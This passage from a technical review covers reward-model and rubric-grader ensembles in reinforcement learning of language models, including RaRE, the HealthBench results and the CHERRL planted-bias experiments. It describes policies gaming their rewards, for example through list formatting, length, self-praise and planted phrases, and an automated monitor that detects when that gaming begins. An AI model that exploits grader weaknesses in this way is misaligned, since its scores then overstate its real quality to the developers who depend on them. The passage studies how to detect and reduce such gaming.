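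$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

When the team used these rewards only to pick the best of many sampled answers, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement kept the true score from falling. Taking the mean failed to do so when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced gaming but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

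The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the scores. The team found $\lambda = 0.5$ worked well for its reward models. On a rubric scale from 0 to 1, the same setting would deduct only 0.01 from the long answer in the fever example, so a developer would need a much larger value.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and were less optimistic. They built some ensembles from models that shared their initial training on general text and others from models trained separately from the start. The separately trained models made more varied errors, and their ensembles worked better. In a summarisation test, when such an ensemble chose the best of many samples, the chosen sample beat the original policy 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles with shared initial training and 85.3% for a single model. The rule for combining scores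 mattered little, and the mean was usually among the best.

Even the more varied ensembles failed where every member had the same preference. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because all the reward models favoured such summaries. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later methods that make ensembles cheaper by sharing most of one model or averaging several models' parameters. Sharing more of the model may also leave the members with more errors in common.

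### Training on two rubric graders

Most rubric studies still train on one grader, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained on two in *Judging the Judges*. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions with five different graders, one per run, using the same rubrics each time. The policies scored between 29.6 and 33.9 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 25.7 before training. The choice of grader therefore changed the score by more than four points.

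Their method, Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE), has each grader read the whole rubric and rate the answer from 1 to 5. It also uses the probability that the grader assigns to each possible rating. If $E_j$ is grader $j$'s average rating under those probabilities and $V_j$ is their variance, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

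Suppose one grader assigns 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 5. Its average rating is 4.1 and its weight is 0.92. Another grader is split evenly between 1 and 5, so its average is 3 and its weight is only 0.2. The combined reward is 0.78. It would be 0.71 if both graders counted equally.

RaRE then drops answers on which the graders strongly disagree, which in the medical runs means a gap of more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale. It does this by replacing a disputed answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. This makes the answer's advantage zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it.

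| Reward used in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, disputed answers dropped | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and dropped | 36.4 |

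The full method scored 2.5 points higher than the best single grader. A plain mean scored lower than DeepSeek alone, so adding a grader can lower the score. Dropping disputed answers helped one pair of graders, but the other pair scored well below either of its members until the researchers added confidence weighting.

This inconsistency may be partly chance. When Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 HealthBench questions, the policy scored 31.4 with no answers dropped, 27.3 with 2% dropped, 33.0 with 5%, and 30.1 with 9%. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation than the filtering itself, since removing 2% of the answers lowered the score by about four points while removing 5% raised it by 1.6. The published confidence intervals account only for variation in the choice of test questions, and the team chose the threshold using questions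 from the same benchmark on which it reports results.

GPT-4o-mini was both a training grader and the final evaluator. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the answers, RaRE still came first. On science questions, where the test has definite correct answers and the team trained five times with different seeds, RaRE scored 41.2 and the best single grader scored 40.6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

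Dropping disputed answers can also hide a real danger. If only one of two graders flags that an answer sends a sick baby home, RaRE gives the answer no penalty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Taking the lower score would penalise that answer, but also good answers that one grader misjudged. For medical training, a developer could drop ordinary disagreements but send any dispute about an emergency to a stronger grader.

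### Comparing the options at equal cost

Two graders need twice as many requests as one, and Liu and colleagues don't adjust for this in their main comparison. No published study appears to compare an ensemble of rubric graders with one stronger grader at equal cost, or to use such an ensemble to train a model on legal answers.

A cheaper change may achieve some of the same benefit. On the 1,000-question test, adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini reward raised the score from 29.6 to 31.4 and more than halved the length of the answers. The plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek also scored 31.4, with two graders instead of one. (That test cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens, which favoured shorter ones.)

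Adding a grader is much more affordable in evaluation than in training. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, costs about $12 to run with o3. One training pass over 20,000 questions with 16 answers each requires 320,000 grading requests, even if each request covers a whole rubric, and using three graders raises that to 960,000.

A stronger grader is probably the better purchase when weak graders make the same mistakes. At the prices in *Rubric Dropout*, one strong verdict costs about as much as 20 weak ones. If the weak graders all miss the same 5% of unmet criteria, even 20 of them can't push the error rate below 5%, and one strong grader with a 3% error rate would do better. But if the weak graders' errors were independent, a majority of three would reach 2.8% for about 15% of the price.

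A developer can estimate how much of the graders' error is shared before training by having experts label a few hundred verdicts and counting the unmet criteria that every cheap grader credits. The developer can also save money by calling the strong grader only when two cheap ones disagree. But the cheap graders agree when they make the same error, so these errors would never reach the strong grader unless the developer also sent it a random sample of the verdicts on which the cheap ones agree.

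Adding another model to a group of graders may help little in law. Most of the models that Shi and colleagues examined made the same kind of mistake with outdated statutes, so a panel of such models could all give credit to an answer that relies on a repealed law. Looking up the statute in a database would be a more independent check than adding another grader.

### Planting a bias and watching for it

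If every grader has the same weakness, it may show in the policy's answers even though the graders' verdicts can't reveal it. Wang and colleagues can test this in their training environment, CHERRL, because they plant the weakness themselves. One grader scores each answer on the rubric, and another adds 0.5 to the reward whenever it finds the planted feature.

They date the onset of gaming to the step where both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature have passed their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

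The team trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following questions, with four planted preferences for each. The policy learned to exploit six of the eight. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was already more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. The last column gives the onset estimated by an automated monitor.

| Planted preference | Questions | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Monitor's estimate |
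|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Within each set of questions, the policy first found the features that were already more common in good answers, probably because ordinary training reinforces such features before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise took longest to find because it was more common in poor answers, but it then did the most harm. The HealthBench policy that learned it scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8.

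Once the policy had found a feature, the share of answers containing it usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features. A larger bonus made features start spreading earlier but had little effect on how fast they spread. These patterns are only suggestive because they come from six cases and one small policy.

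The monitor is a language model that examines the training log. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted preference or the separate clean score. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, counts how often the change appears and then searches for the step where it began. Its best version found gaming in all six runs. Its estimate of the starting step was off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because the fixed format emerged gradually. On HealthBench, it was never more than seven steps off. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 checkpoints without comparing them over time, missed all three HealthBench cases.

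This kind of monitoring costs about five cents per run, far less than another training grader. However, the monitor sometimes misidentified the trick, as in the run with blessings, where it reported padding and self-referential commentary instead. A developer should therefore read the answers it flags before rewriting a criterion. All six test runs contained gaming, so they don't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm. A planted phrase is also easier to spot than a gradual rise in plausible but unnecessary medical advice.

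### Perfect grading of an incomplete rubric

More accurate grading can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Even three graders who applied the rubric perfectly would all score the long answer about the baby above the short one, and none would penalize a wrong dose in it.

Requiring models to agree on criteria can make a rubric less complete. In *ConRub-Med*, three different models propose criteria, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. In a blinded comparison, two medical experts rated the resulting rubrics as more clinically relevant than those from one model. But if only one of the three models proposes treating a fever in a six-week-old as an emergency, the method discards the most important criterion. Every grader could then apply the rubric correctly and still reward an answer that tells the parent to wait.
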